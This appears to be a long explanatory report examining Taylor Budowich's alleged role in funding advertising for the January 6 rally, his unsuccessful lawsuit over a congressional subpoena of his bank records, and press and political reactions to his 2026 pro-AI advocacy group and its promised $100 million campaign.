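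The House Select Committee investigating the January 6 attack deposed Budowich under oath on December 22, 2021. It released the transcript with 18 others on December 29, 2022, according to Daily Kos' *Jan 6 committee releases 19 witness transcripts including interviews with Trump Jr* (2022). In a letter explaining why it wanted to hear from Budowich, the committee had said it had "reason to believe" that he directed about $200,000 to a nonprofit to advertise the rally, and that the nonprofit did not know where the money came from, according to WhoWhatWhy's *Did Trump Spokesman Hide Assets on January 6?* The letter did not name the nonprofit. It set out what investigators suspected before they questioned him, so it is weaker evidence than testimony or tax records.

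Two days after the deposition, Budowich sued over his bank records. In the suit, his lawyers acknowledged that he had been involved in planning the event, which they described as a peaceful, lawful rally to celebrate Trump's accomplishments.

### The donor and the fundraiser

Planning for the rally began before Budowich appears in the record. Trump announced it on Twitter on December 19, 2020, writing "Be there, will be wild!" According to the January 6 Select Committee's final report, an executive at Women for America First, a pro-Trump group, asked the National Park Service within six hours to move an event planned for Biden's inauguration to January 6. The group's permit eventually allowed Trump to speak on the Ellipse.

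The money came from Julie Fancelli, an heiress to the Publix supermarket fortune. On December 20 she heard a broadcast by Alex Jones, the host of the conspiracy-minded show InfoWars, telling his audience that Trump needed their help. The next day she called Caroline Wren, a Republican fundraiser linked to the Trump campaign. Fancelli wanted to see a lot of people in Washington and asked what that would cost, Wren told the committee. The two worked out a $3 million budget.

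On December 26, Wren, who had worked with Budowich on the 2020 campaign, texted him from Fancelli's home to say how much she had just been given for "our bus project", according to Mother Jones, a left-leaning magazine. He replied "Lololol" and later added, "Rich people are so odd." The word "our" suggests that he and Wren had already discussed bringing people to Washington by bus, though she may have meant a wider group of colleagues.

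Budowich then texted Katrina Pierson, another former Trump campaign adviser: "Have big money for the rally on the 6th." He asked her to call him.

Wren and Budowich seem to have had the promise of money before they knew who was running the event. On the morning of December 26, Wren asked Justin Caporale, who had produced events for Trump's campaigns, who was organizing the rally. Caporale replied that he had thought it was Women for America First but no longer believed so, and would find out. In the January 6 Select Committee's *Deposition of Justin Caporale* (2022), he testified that he believed Budowich had also contacted him around that time about who was involved in the production, though he did not remember the exact conversations. A few days later, Women for America First hired him to manage the production.

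Fancelli had approached Wren five days before the December 26 text messages, and she had also been in touch with Jones's staff, who pointed her to one of the rally's organizers. Mother Jones therefore overstated the messages' role in the funding when it wrote that they "set in motion" the flow of millions of dollars. It also wrote that they helped the White House take over what had been a more grassroots effort.

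The magazine's claim about the takeover is stronger. Pierson negotiated the list of speakers with the White House, and on January 4 she met Trump to discuss the event. If Budowich's text brought her in, it may have mattered more than the advertising. It may also have made the rally on the Ellipse less extreme, because Pierson worked to keep Jones and two other leaders of the "Stop the Steal" movement off Trump's stage. The committee's narrative of the planning does not say who recruited her.

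### The nonprofit and the advertisements

The committee found that Fancelli's budget set aside $500,000 for a busing program and a central advertising campaign by the Tea Party Express. It set aside another $500,000 to help Women for America First and Jones organize. Budowich's years at the Tea Party Express under Sal Russo plausibly explain why that group got the advertising, and they are consistent with the committee's suspicion that he arranged it.

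A nonprofit called the State Tea Party Express took the money. It received $200,000 from Fancelli in 2020, according to a tax return described in *Publix heiress-backed Jan. 6 group spent $180K on rally*, by the liberal watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW). The nonprofit reported little spending that year and entered 2021 with most of her gift still in the bank, where it made up almost half of the balance.

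According to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles political groups, the nonprofit reported spending $179,879 on "Rally advertising production and advertising" in its next tax return. The return did not give the rally's date, but CREW concluded that the entry appeared to refer to January 6, which is very likely given the donor and the timing. Most of the gift went to radio and digital advertising, and $30,000 went to a texting campaign aimed at "high-propensity" Trump rally-goers, people thought especially likely to attend.

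Russo told the Washington Post that the money paid for radio ads and social media posts aimed at Trump's supporters, and that he had given the committee his records of the donation.

| Step | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fancelli's budget for bringing people to Washington | $3 million | January 6 Select Committee |
| Share for buses and Tea Party Express advertising | $500,000 | January 6 Select Committee |
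| Fancelli's gift to the State Tea Party Express | $200,000 | CREW, from the 2020 tax return |
| Rally advertising and production | $179,879 | InfluenceWatch, from the following tax return |
| Texting campaign paid for from the gift | $30,000 | InfluenceWatch |

Popular Information wrote that Budowich directed "over $200,000" for radio and social media advertisements, but the tax returns support a slightly lower figure. The nonprofit received a gift of $200,000 and reported spending about $180,000 on the rally. It may have spent some of the difference in the last days of 2020, but the total would reach $200,000 only if the whole gift went on advertising, and would exceed it only with money from another source. The committee's own estimate, "about $200,000", is a safer description of what Budowich is said to have directed.

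The returns document the donor, the nonprofit and the amounts much better than they document Budowich's role. The $179,879 entry lists what the money was for but does not name the firms that made the ads or bought the airtime, so it does not show whether any of the money passed through a company of his or whether he earned anything from the work. WhoWhatWhy was investigating a for-profit company in connection with Budowich, but noted that the committee's subpoena concerned the nonprofit.

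Popular Information also wrote that the money was "funneled through a dark-money nonprofit" and traced to Fancelli after Budowich lost his lawsuit. The first part is fair, since people who heard the ads could not have known that she had paid for them. The second part overstates the importance of the bank records, because her name was also in the nonprofit's 2020 tax return and in the records that Russo gave the committee.

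The advertising was a small part of the effort to draw a crowd. The gift to the State Tea Party Express was one-fifteenth of Fancelli's planned budget, and the campaign had at most eleven days between Wren's text and the rally. Trump had already been promoting the date to his followers for a week. The founders of Women for America First ran a Facebook group that had gained about 365,000 members in less than a day after the election. Another organizer, Ali Alexander, was offering free seats on charter buses, and Wren told him she could pay for the buses. Nobody has shown how many people came because of the radio ads or the text messages.

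### The texts about a march

Budowich texted Wren that Trump needed to end his speech with something like "Now go march on the capital. march to save America," according to the newsletter Popular Information, which gave no date for the message. It reported that investigators asked Budowich about the text in his deposition, but not how he answered.

The text is the most damaging piece of evidence against him, because Trump did send the crowd to the Capitol. Whether he did so because of Budowich is another question. Several other people were discussing the same idea:

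- On December 29, Caporale texted Wren that after Trump's speech there might be a call to march to the Capitol "and make noise". The committee called this the earliest sign it had found that Trump planned such a call.
- On January 2, Pierson told Wren that Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, had said Trump would call on everyone to march there.
- On January 4, Kylie Kremer of Women for America First told a Trump ally that the president would have them march, and asked him to keep it secret.
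- On January 5, Alexander told a journalist that Trump was "supposed to order us" to the Capitol.

Cassidy Hutchinson, an aide to Meadows, testified that she overheard talk of the march inside the White House in late December or early January. Trump wanted to walk with the crowd, even after his advisers tried to talk him out of it. His speechwriters added the march to their draft on January 5.

Budowich may have suggested the march early, or he may have repeated something he heard from Wren or Caporale. The date of his text would help settle this. If he sent it before December 29, he was among the first people known to have proposed the idea. Even then, it would take more evidence to show that Wren passed the suggestion on and that it reached Trump.

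The committee's narrative of the rally's planning names Budowich once, in a passage about what he knew. Pierson texted him and Caporale that Trump expected something "intimate" and would "then send everyone over to the Capitol." Caporale initially redacted this message in the documents he gave the committee, and revealed it only after other witnesses had produced it. In that passage, the committee did not accuse Budowich of deciding on the march or expecting violence.

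The message shows that Budowich had inside knowledge. Pierson had told him that Trump meant to send the crowd to the Capitol, where Congress would be in session. Two days before the rally, Kremer was asking for secrecy about the march, so people who came because of an advertisement may have expected only a speech on the Ellipse.

### Whether he was a "key operative"

Popular Information described Budowich as "a key operative in the effort to undermine" the 2020 election result and wrote that he worked closely with Donald Trump Jr. and Kimberly Guilfoyle, then Trump Jr.'s girlfriend, to overturn it. It cited the advertising and the text about the march as evidence. Whether this evidence supports calling him "a key operative" depends on what "the effort" includes.

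The description is reasonable if it means that Budowich promoted the rally. He was one of the first people Wren told about the $3 million, he brought the news to Pierson, and the committee believed that he arranged the advertising. But promoting a rally with a permit is lawful, even if the speakers make false claims about an election. Many people who helped stage the event had no part in anything else.

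The rally was only one part of a much larger effort to reverse Biden's victory. A deputy press secretary who was with Trump the evening before the rally said he wanted Republicans in Congress to send electoral votes back to the states instead of certifying them. Hutchinson understood that Trump wanted people at the Capitol because Congress was counting the votes there. She also recalled a call with conservative House members that included talk of using the march to encourage Congress to delay the count.

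Budowich's text to Wren links him to this pressure more closely than the advertising does, because it concerned where the crowd should go after the speech. He was proposing to send thousands of angry people to the place where Congress was about to confirm Trump's defeat, and it is hard to see any purpose for a march there except to influence the count. But in the words Popular Information quoted, he did not mention the count or ask anyone to enter the building. Americans regularly march on the Capitol to press Congress, and most of these marches are legal.

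The claim about Trump Jr. and Guilfoyle has weaker support. Both had dinner with the president on December 27, and Guilfoyle spoke to Wren by phone during the meal. Wren also sent her talking points about the buses coming to Washington. Several calls among senior White House staff followed, which the committee thought probably reflected how seriously the White House took the event. So Guilfoyle connected Fancelli's project to the president, but the committee's account of that evening does not mention Budowich. Budowich worked for Trump Jr. that year, so the two men were probably in regular contact, but that does not show that they worked together to overturn the election.

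Budowich had a supporting role in assembling the crowd, and he wanted Trump to send it to the Capitol. At least on this evidence, "key" is too strong a word for his part in the wider effort. Pierson dealt directly with Trump and Meadows, Wren controlled the budget, and Trump's lawyers Rudy Giuliani and John Eastman supplied the false claims about fraud.

Popular Information's headline calls him a "January 6 operative", which could also suggest that he took part in the attack. In its account of the violent groups, the committee reported that members of the Three Percenters, a militia movement, were organizing in response to Trump's December 19 tweet, a week before Wren texted Budowich about the money. One California group linked to the movement exchanged messages about bringing hatchets and bats, and users of a pro-Trump message board shared maps of the tunnels under the Capitol. The committee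 did not connect Budowich to any of these people in that account.

His critics can still argue that he should have foreseen trouble, since a larger crowd was more dangerous whatever its members had planned. Some of his colleagues had warnings. Pierson told Meadows that she was worried about "crazy people" at the event and about plans to protest at the Capitol. Jason Miller, a senior campaign adviser, sent Meadows a link to an online discussion where users talked about gallows and about breaking through the doors. These messages to Meadows don't show what Budowich knew about the risk of violence.

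No prosecutor is known to have charged Budowich over the rally, the advertising or the attack. Popular Information, which was arguing against him, mentioned no charge. The committee could not have charged him, because Congress can only refer a case to the Justice Department.

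## The lawsuit over Budowich's bank records

On December 24, 2021, Budowich sued the Select Committee, its members, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and his bank, JPMorgan Chase, over a subpoena for his account records. The bank gave the committee the records that day. A judge dismissed the case in June 2022, and Budowich's appeal ended the following March without a ruling on his arguments.

### Two subpoenas and a Christmas Eve deadline

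The committee first subpoenaed Budowich. A day later, before he had produced anything, it subpoenaed JPMorgan without telling him. The second subpoena covered a much longer period.

| | Subpoena to Budowich | Subpoena to JPMorgan |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | November 22, 2021 | November 23, 2021 |
| Financial records sought | Accounts and transactions connected with the rally | Records of Budowich and his company, Conservative Strategies, Inc. |
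| Period | December 19, 2020 to January 31, 2021 | October 1, 2020 to November 23, 2021 |
| Records delivered | December 14 and 17, 2021 | December 24, 2021 |

Budowich's lawyers attached their letters and emails with the committee and the bank to their *Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (Dempsey, Bean and Burns, 2022). The committee first gave JPMorgan until December 7. The two sides discussed whether a federal bank-privacy law applied, and the committee moved the deadline to December 24, a date the bank chose.

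On December 16, Budowich's lawyers, who had heard that Congress might ask for his records, wrote to JPMorgan to object. On December 21, while Budowich was in Washington for his deposition, the bank sent a notice to his address in Sacramento. The bank said it would hand over the records at 5 p.m. on December 24 unless he sent documents that legally obliged it to stop. His lawyers' letter reached the bank on December 22.

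Budowich said he received the notice at 7 p.m. Eastern time on December 23, which left him 22 hours, with the courts closed for the holiday. His lawyers asked the committee to wait until January 3, and it refused. The lawyers had seen only the cover page of the subpoena when they sued.

### Budowich's arguments

In the original *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (Dempsey, Bean and Burns, 2021), his lawyers made several objections:

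- **Notice.** They relied on the Right to Financial Privacy Act, a 1978 law under which federal authorities must generally tell a bank's customer about a subpoena and allow at least ten days for a challenge.
- **The committee's membership.** The House had resolved that Pelosi "shall appoint" 13 members, five of them after consulting the Republican leader, Kevin McCarthy. She appointed only nine.
- **The committee's purpose.** Congress may investigate in order to write laws, but it may not act as a police force or expose people for the sake of it. The lawyers quoted committee members who had promised to hold people accountable.
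- **Privacy and free association.** They argued that the records would reveal his lawful political work to his opponents.

In their *Motion for Summary Affirmance* (Letter, Tatelman and Columbus, 2022), the House's lawyers gave a different account of the empty seats. They wrote that Pelosi had offered to appoint three of McCarthy's five nominees and asked him for two replacements, but that he withdrew all five names.

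In February 2022 Budowich added three claims against JPMorgan under California law. He alleged that the bank had delayed its notice to punish him for his politics, and cited critical remarks about Trump by its chief executive, Jamie Dimon. A simpler explanation is that the bank was careless or slow. Whatever its motive, the bank had held the subpoena for four weeks before writing to him, which was the most sympathetic part of his case.

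### Why the court could not order the records returned

Judge James Boasberg, an Obama appointee, refused Budowich's first emergency request on December 29 because the bank had already delivered the records. Budowich then asked him to order the committee to return, seal off or destroy them. Boasberg refused again on January 20, ruling that he had "no jurisdiction" to order Congress to return documents it had received (The Washington Times, 2022). He added that Budowich could not have sued the committee even before the bank delivered the records.

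The obstacle was the Speech or Debate Clause of the Constitution, under which members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either chamber. The clause is meant to stop presidents and judges from intimidating legislators. Courts have long applied it to other legislative work, including investigations and subpoenas. It protects members from the lawsuit itself, so a judge who finds that it applies cannot decide whether they acted lawfully.

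Boasberg explained this in his June 23, 2022, opinion, which the House attached to its *Motion for Summary Affirmance*. He followed *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund*, a 1975 Supreme Court decision that also concerned a congressional subpoena to a bank. Under *Eastland*, a judge takes only a "cursory look" at the facts to decide whether the investigation serves a legitimate task of Congress and whether the target falls within the investigation.

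An appeals court had already found that the committee had a valid legislative purpose, and Budowich's lawyers had conceded that it had "some legislative purpose", such as improving the training of the Capitol Police. Boasberg considered it enough that the House had told the committee to examine how "financing" contributed to the attack and that investigators had reason to believe Budowich had directed money to promote the rally.

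The dispute over the nine members made no difference because the immunity applies even if a committee breaks the House's own rules or is alleged to have violated the Constitution. A 2017 appeals ruling also barred judges from ordering a committee to return, destroy or refrain from publishing subpoenaed documents. In May 2022 Judge Timothy Kelly, a Trump appointee, had likewise found the committee immune when the Republican National Committee sued over a different subpoena.

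This rule is hard on people in Budowich's position. Someone who refuses to obey a subpoena can challenge it in court if prosecuted for contempt of Congress. Budowich did not have that option, because the bank held the records and chose to comply. With more notice, he might have sued JPMorgan alone before it handed over the records. Trump sued his banks and accountants over congressional subpoenas in 2019, and the Supreme Court considered the substance of his objections.

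### The claims against JPMorgan

Boasberg considered the nine claims against the bank separately and rejected them all. The most important concerned the Right to Financial Privacy Act, because it was the basis for Budowich's complaint about notice. The act restricts what a bank may give to a "Government authority", defined as "any agency or department of the United States". JPMorgan argued that this definition does not include Congress.

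Budowich's lawyers replied that people often call Congress a department of the government, and cited the Supreme Court's 1803 reference to "the judicial department". Boasberg agreed with the bank, writing that the words ordinarily refer to the executive branch. The legislative history supported this reading, since the Justice and Treasury departments had proposed a provision covering Congress and Congress left it out. The act's waiting periods therefore did not apply, so the bank's late letter did not violate them.

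Budowich's constitutional claims failed because JPMorgan is a private company, and obeying a subpoena did not make it part of the government. They were also moot because the bank had delivered the records and did not plan to send more.

The California claims failed mainly because the state's financial privacy law lets banks comply with subpoenas. Refusing a congressional subpoena can also be a federal crime. Boasberg saw no indication that JPMorgan had meant to harm Budowich, and found it unclear what harm he had suffered "beyond a compressed timeframe".

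### The appeal and the questions left open

Budowich appealed on August 22, 2022, but his company did not join the appeal. The House and JPMorgan asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal without full briefing or argument. On January 23, 2023, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Budowich v. Pelosi* (2023). Both judges later sided with the White House over the Associated Press's access to the Oval Office.

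Katsas and Rao wrote that the merits were "not so clear" as to justify a shortcut. They told the parties to address whether the committee itself was immune, as opposed to its members. The question has some basis in the clause, which mentions "Senators and Representatives" but not committees. They also asked whether it mattered that the committee had finished its work and ceased to exist.

The court dismissed the appeal on March 8, 2023, without answering either question, because the parties had agreed to end it, according to the D.C. Circuit's final order in *Budowich v. Pelosi* (2023). That left Boasberg's dismissal in place. The judges did not give the terms of the agreement or the reason for it. *Budowich v. Pelosi*, a case summary by the Levin Center, which studies congressional oversight, lists the case as complete.

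A later case makes Budowich's chances on appeal look weaker. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by Ralph de la Torre, a former hospital executive, against a Senate committee and twenty of its members, calling his arguments "wholly meritless". De la Torre had challenged a subpoena to testify and the committee's contempt votes, not a demand for bank records, but the clause protected the committee as well as its members.

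Because Boasberg found the House defendants immune, his June ruling did not settle whether a committee of nine complied with the House resolution or whether the committee had violated Budowich's constitutional rights. When he denied an emergency order in January, he had said as a fallback that, if he had jurisdiction, he would defer to the House on the committee's membership and would not find the subpoena too broad.

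The ruling also does not prove that Budowich arranged the rally advertising. Boasberg referred to the committee's "knowledge of Budowich's role in funding the Ellipse rally", but he was deciding whether the lawsuit could proceed and had not tested the committee's suspicions.

### Was he trying to hide the donor?

Popular Information presented the lawsuit as an attempt to keep the records secret and protect the source of the rally money. The claim about secrecy is accurate, since Budowich asked the court to stop the committee from inspecting, using or disclosing the records and to order it to return them.

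He also openly wanted to protect the people who paid him. His lawyers wrote in their *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition to Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* (2022) that parts of his business "rely on discretion" and that disclosing clients' payments would threaten its "very existence". They were particularly worried about the committee's upcoming televised hearings.

The second part, about the source of the rally money, is an inference. Neither complaint mentions Fancelli or contains a request for the court to protect a donor. That is weak evidence, because a plaintiff trying to hide a donor would be unlikely to say so. The records Budowich had already given the committee are better evidence.

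Before he sued, Budowich had given the committee 440 documents, about 1,737 pages. According to his lawyers, they included enough information to identify every rally-related transaction in his accounts between December 19, 2020 and January 31, 2021. He had also answered questions under oath about payments "made and received" in connection with his part in planning the rally. If those records were complete, the committee already had the account information about the rally money for that period. His lawsuit challenged only the subpoena to the bank.

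Budowich was cooperating under subpoena, and his lawyers put objections on record even as they handed over the documents. Because he and his lawyers had selected what to produce, the committee had reason to want the bank's copies, which would let investigators check whether he had left out any payments. On December 1 a committee lawyer had also asked them to search his backups for text messages and to explain if he no longer had them. Boasberg wrote that Budowich had "substantially complied" with his own subpoena, and the House did not accuse him of hiding transactions when it asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal.

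The bank subpoena's longer period suggests another motive. His lawyers objected especially to the start date of October 1, 2020, more than a month before the election and well before anyone was planning the rally. Records from those weeks could reveal his other political clients and be useful to Democrats on the committee, so he had good reason to fight over them even if he had nothing to hide about Fancelli.

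The committee had held the bank records since the day Budowich sued, six months before the court dismissed the case, so the dismissal gave investigators no new information about Fancelli.

In the court papers, the lawyers' description of Budowich's documents and testimony suggests that some payments connected with the rally passed through accounts he controlled. The nonprofit's tax returns do not show this. The lawyers did not state the amounts, who made the payments or whether he kept any of the money.

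## Popular Information's report and other reactions to the appointment

Popular Information sharply attacked Budowich himself in an article on March 31, 2026, while most other criticism of AI money that year concerned Sacks, Leading the Future or federal preemption. The article argued that AI money was going, through a nonprofit that hides its donors, to a man who had "shown a willingness to go to extreme lengths" for Trump. It added that the help came at a critical time, because Trump's approval rating was at a historic low and some Republicans feared losing Congress.

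Popular Information's report drew partly on documents, including Budowich's text about a march on the Capitol, which congressional investigators had uncovered. The newsletter also found deleted pages from the group's website in the Bing search engine and cited campaign finance reports for committees funded by Meta, the owner of Facebook.

Popular Information took some of its points from other news organizations. It used "reportedly" for both the $100 million plan and the annoyance of Trump's allies. Its only comments from Budowich came from his Fox News interview, and it did not mention trying to ask him about January 6.

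Popular Information's claims about motive are its own judgment. It wrote that Budowich had been "handed a boatload of AI cash to reverse this dynamic," meaning the Republicans' decline, but it did not know who had given money or how much. Budowich had described a campaign to support policymakers who stood with Trump on AI, which could mean attacking some Republicans. Still, he had spent two years running a super PAC for Trump, so it was reasonable to expect him to want Trump's party to keep Congress.

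The argument is strongest on secrecy, because the public could not see at the time who was paying for the rally advertising or for Securing American Greatness, the nonprofit Budowich later ran. "Extreme lengths" is an opinion, and the text about the march is the best evidence for it.

### Does the industry's money favor Republicans?

Much of the article covers other AI committees. Popular Information wrote that AI companies and executives had committed nearly $200 million before the Innovation Council appeared, which roughly matches the combined figures it reported for Leading the Future ($125 million) and Meta ($65 million). It argued that some of these committees called themselves bipartisan but leaned Republican.

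| Money | Republican side | Democratic side | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's support for candidates, to mid-March 2026 | $2.9 million | $2.5 million | Popular Information |
| Leading the Future's transfers to affiliates, first quarter | $8 million, including $3 million for Florida | $5 million | Axios |
| Meta's affiliates, early 2026 | $1.3 million spent in Texas | $750,000 received for Illinois | Popular Information |

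By mid-March, about 54 percent of Leading the Future's direct support had gone to Republicans. Because that is close to an even split, Popular Information's case for a partisan lean depended on other evidence.

The newsletter pointed to the $2.3 million that the group's Democratic affiliate, Think Big, had spent attacking Alex Bores. The total later passed $8 million, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026). But Bores lost the primary to another Democrat, Micah Lasher, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), so the attack gave Republicans no obvious advantage. The spending is better evidence of hostility to AI regulation than of hostility to Democrats.

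Popular Information's point about Democrats in safe districts is fair, but it did not address whether the Republicans were also running in safe seats. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission, the group's Republican affiliate, accounted for more than three quarters of AI-related PAC spending in Texas's congressional races through mid-March. Primary spending mostly affects who becomes the nominee, and in a safe seat it does little for either party's chances of controlling Congress.

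The pledge of $5 million for Byron Donalds in Florida is stronger evidence. Adding it to the mid-March figures raises the Republican share to about 76 percent. The FEC reports published in April show a smaller imbalance. Axios reported that Leading the Future gave American Mission and Think Big $5 million each in the first quarter and sent another $3 million to American Mission Florida. The whole difference between the parties came from Florida, where the governor's race has no direct effect on control of Congress.

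Popular Information's remaining argument was that several of the group's largest donors also supported Trump. That shows who paid, but not which party benefited.

The evidence that Meta favors Republicans is weaker. The $1.3 million is spending by its Republican committee through February 23, while the $750,000 is money its Democratic committee received that month. Texas also held its primary two weeks before Illinois, so spending there naturally came first. Together the two sums are less than 5 percent of the $45 million Meta had given to the super PAC expected to fund both committees. The newsletter hedged by writing that the super PAC "so far" appeared to favor Republicans.

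In the same quarter, the AI safety side, by contrast, gave more to Democrats. Public First PAC, a super PAC tied to Public First Action, sent $740,000 to an affiliate that supports Democrats and $300,000 to one that supports Republicans, according to Axios. In a May article about AI and cryptocurrency groups, The Intercept (2026) said that having separate affiliates for each party can help with fundraising, because some donors want to give to only one party, and can also obscure where the money came from.

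Leading the Future leaned modestly Republican overall by the spring, mostly because of one state race. These figures come from the primary season. Spending on close general-election races would be a better test, because those races decide which party controls Congress.

A modest Republican lean also fits better with the newsletter's explanation for Budowich's role, because Trump's allies would have had less reason to want a new group if the existing ones had already been giving nearly all their money to Republicans.

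### Trump's allies and critics on the right

Sacks endorsed the Innovation Council at its launch, but in the statement reporters quoted, he praised the group without mentioning Budowich. Stephen Miller praised Budowich's loyalty, but Popular Information did not give the date or occasion of the remark, so Miller may not have been talking about the new job.

Some Republicans had criticized Trump's AI policy before Budowich's group launched. In November 2025 Marjorie Taylor Greene, a retiring Republican congresswoman from Georgia, wrote on X that states "must retain the right to regulate and make laws on AI." Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies blamed Sacks for the policy's unpopularity. He told Weigel that Sacks represented Big Tech, whose interests were "fundamentally misaligned with the base," and that Trump should listen to religious Americans, workers and child-safety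 advocates.

On January 19, 2026, Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, a White House correspondent for the conservative Daily Signal, described the dispute to Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. She said four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention, and three of them had united against the technology investors who wanted faster AI development. *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026) identifies one of the three as a populist coalition worried about jobs and manufacturing.

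None of these remarks was about Budowich. His loyalty to Trump could reassure officials who resented AI donors' help for Democrats, but it was unlikely to satisfy Toscano and Greene, who objected to the policy his group was promoting with Sacks's support.

### Democrats, watchdogs and AI safety groups

Democrats had also criticized the industry's influence before the launch. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut said in November 2025 that "the AI industry controls this White House," according to Weigel. Popular Information's article could support Murphy's view, although a group led by Trump's former aide might equally show that the White House is drawing on the industry's money.

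On April 15, 2026, 14 organizations, including child-safety and AI safety groups, asked Democratic members of Congress to reject Leading the Future's endorsement. Like Popular Information, they stressed in The Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026) that Trump's biggest backers funded the super PAC. They addressed Yvette Clarke, Josh Gottheimer and three other Democrats by name. The endorsements show that the super PAC was still courting Democrats.

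The Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog that organized the letter, mentioned the Innovation Council in a separate statement that day. It called the group Sacks's "own" super PAC and mocked it for launching with $0, citing an FEC filing. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) did not name Budowich and seems to have confused the nonprofit with Innovation Council PAC, a separate committee that was about to close and whose empty account does not show how much money the nonprofit had.

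Campaign finance specialists concentrated on groups whose spending they could trace:

- **Campaign Legal Center.** In May it complained to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big had each sent more than 90 percent of their spending to two Delaware corporations. The center alleged that this concealed which companies made the advertisements, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).
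- **Shanna Ports.** A lawyer at the same center, she told The Intercept in May that election advertising by front groups is "anonymous to voters," especially when a group's name gives no hint of who is behind it.
- **Michael Beckel.** In June the director of money in politics reform at Issue One, a bipartisan nonprofit, said such spending "really helps shape who is at the table" when Congress writes laws, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026). AI-focused super PACs had by then spent $43.3 million on congressional races.
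- **Demand Progress.** This progressive group launched a website to track Leading the Future's spending through FEC filings, Common Dreams reported.

These comments were not about Budowich, but Ports's point about names applies to his group, because voters cannot tell from the name "Innovation Council" that a former Trump aide leads it. The complaint against American Mission and Think Big also qualifies Popular Information's emphasis on dark money, because super PACs, which must name their donors, can still make it hard to see who does their work.

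The Revolving Door Project paid more attention to Sacks than to Budowich. After Sacks left his post as AI czar, it published a long criticism of his investments and policies that didn't mention Budowich or the Innovation Council. Its July list of "AI villains" included Sacks, Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not Budowich. The omission is understandable because the project was tracking the people who shaped Trump's AI policy, and Budowich's job was to promote it.

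AI safety groups mainly responded to the industry's spending by raising money. On June 30, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. Its organizers credited a backlash against pro-AI super PACs that were attacking candidates who favored regulation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). They were probably referring to the attacks on Bores and others, since the Innovation Council had no known election spending. The explanation also made the group look good while it was still asking for donations.

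In July, Public First Action began a $15 million project to win support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The group did not present the project as a response to Budowich, but it was now competing with him for the same politicians. Republicans who feared a bad score from the Innovation Council could hope for help from Public First Action.

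In April, Leading the Future's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, said they would keep choosing candidates based on commitment to a national AI framework, Axios reported. They did not add support for Trump as a condition. Fox News, Bloomberg and Popular Information did not quote any AI company about Budowich in their reports on the new group.

### How news coverage differed

Most of the early coverage began with the money. Axios called the launch "the latest push by a big-money group to promote a deregulation agenda." Macias, at Fox News, described it as a major escalation and quoted only Budowich. Birnbaum, at Bloomberg, also began with the $100 million, but she called the group a "dark money" organization and wrote that public opinion was turning against AI. Neither Macias nor Birnbaum mentioned January 6.

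There is a good case for this emphasis because the news was that another large group planned to influence the midterms, and readers who cared about AI law needed to know its budget, aims and methods. Budowich's part in the rally had been public for years and did not show which AI laws he would support. The weakness was that the headlines featured a sum reporters could not check.

Popular Information also had good reason to emphasize Budowich's past. When a group hides its donors, its leader's record is one of the few things the public can examine, and the advertising for the January 6 rally had also involved a wealthy donor and a nonprofit. Bloomberg's report covered his work for MAGA Inc. and the White House but not the rally advertising, and Fox News identified him only as the group's founder. However, the newsletter's headline made him sound more central to January 6 than the evidence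 shows.

The trade publication MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* incorrectly described Budowich as an AI adviser to Trump, which was Sacks's role. It also reported that Democratic senator Chris Coons, Republican senator Thom Tillis and Republican congressman Nathan Moran had each received an A+ rating.

The ratings almost certainly came from another organization. In May 2025 the Council for Innovation Promotion, which campaigns for stronger intellectual property rights, gave its only A+ grades to the same three people, according to IPWatchdog's *Second C4IP Congressional Scorecard Finds Pro-Innovation Efforts Lacking Among Most DC Lawmakers* (2025). The mistake matters because a top grade for Coons would suggest that Budowich's group was willing to support Democrats.

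### Replies from Budowich and his group

Budowich has no known public reply to Popular Information's article, though his lawyers had defended the rally as lawful during the bank records case.

When Transformer asked the group in June about the closure of Innovation Council PAC, a spokesperson dismissed it as a "lame story" that unnamed people had failed to sell to "more reputable publications." Transformer replied that nobody had tipped it off and that it had checked the FEC's website out of curiosity. The group did not respond in November when Hashim asked about the directors from Sacks's firm.

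## What public records show of the promised $100 million

A month after the November 3 election, no known public record shows Innovation Council Action spending money on a federal race or giving any to another political committee. The available records mostly cover the group's legal structure: a committee that never held any money, an order, in effect for 11 minutes, to dissolve the nonprofit, a list of directors, and one lobbyist's registration.

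The group may still have spent a fair amount, because a 501(c)(4) can fund lobbying and issue advertising without reporting it to the FEC. But $100 million is more than all the AI super PACs together spent on House and Senate races, and election spending on that scale would have been very hard to hide.

### The committee that never raised money

Innovation Council PAC registered with the FEC in October 2025, within weeks of Budowich's departure from the White House, with Charles Gantt as treasurer. It had not yet raised or spent anything, so it registered before it had to. Whoever created it probably wanted it ready for election spending.

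As of April 30, 2026, the committee had raised nothing, spent nothing and had no cash, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which draws on FEC data.

On April 29, a month after Budowich announced the group, Gantt filed to dissolve the nonprofit, Innovation Council Action, then filed to revoke the dissolution 11 minutes later. The next day he filed to terminate Innovation Council PAC. Transformer reported these filings in June without explaining them.

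The most likely explanation is a clerical mistake. Gantt closed the PAC the next day, so he may have meant to close it on April 29 and filed for the wrong entity. It is also unlikely that the group's backers abandoned a $100 million project and changed their minds within eleven minutes. The group has not publicly confirmed this or any other explanation.

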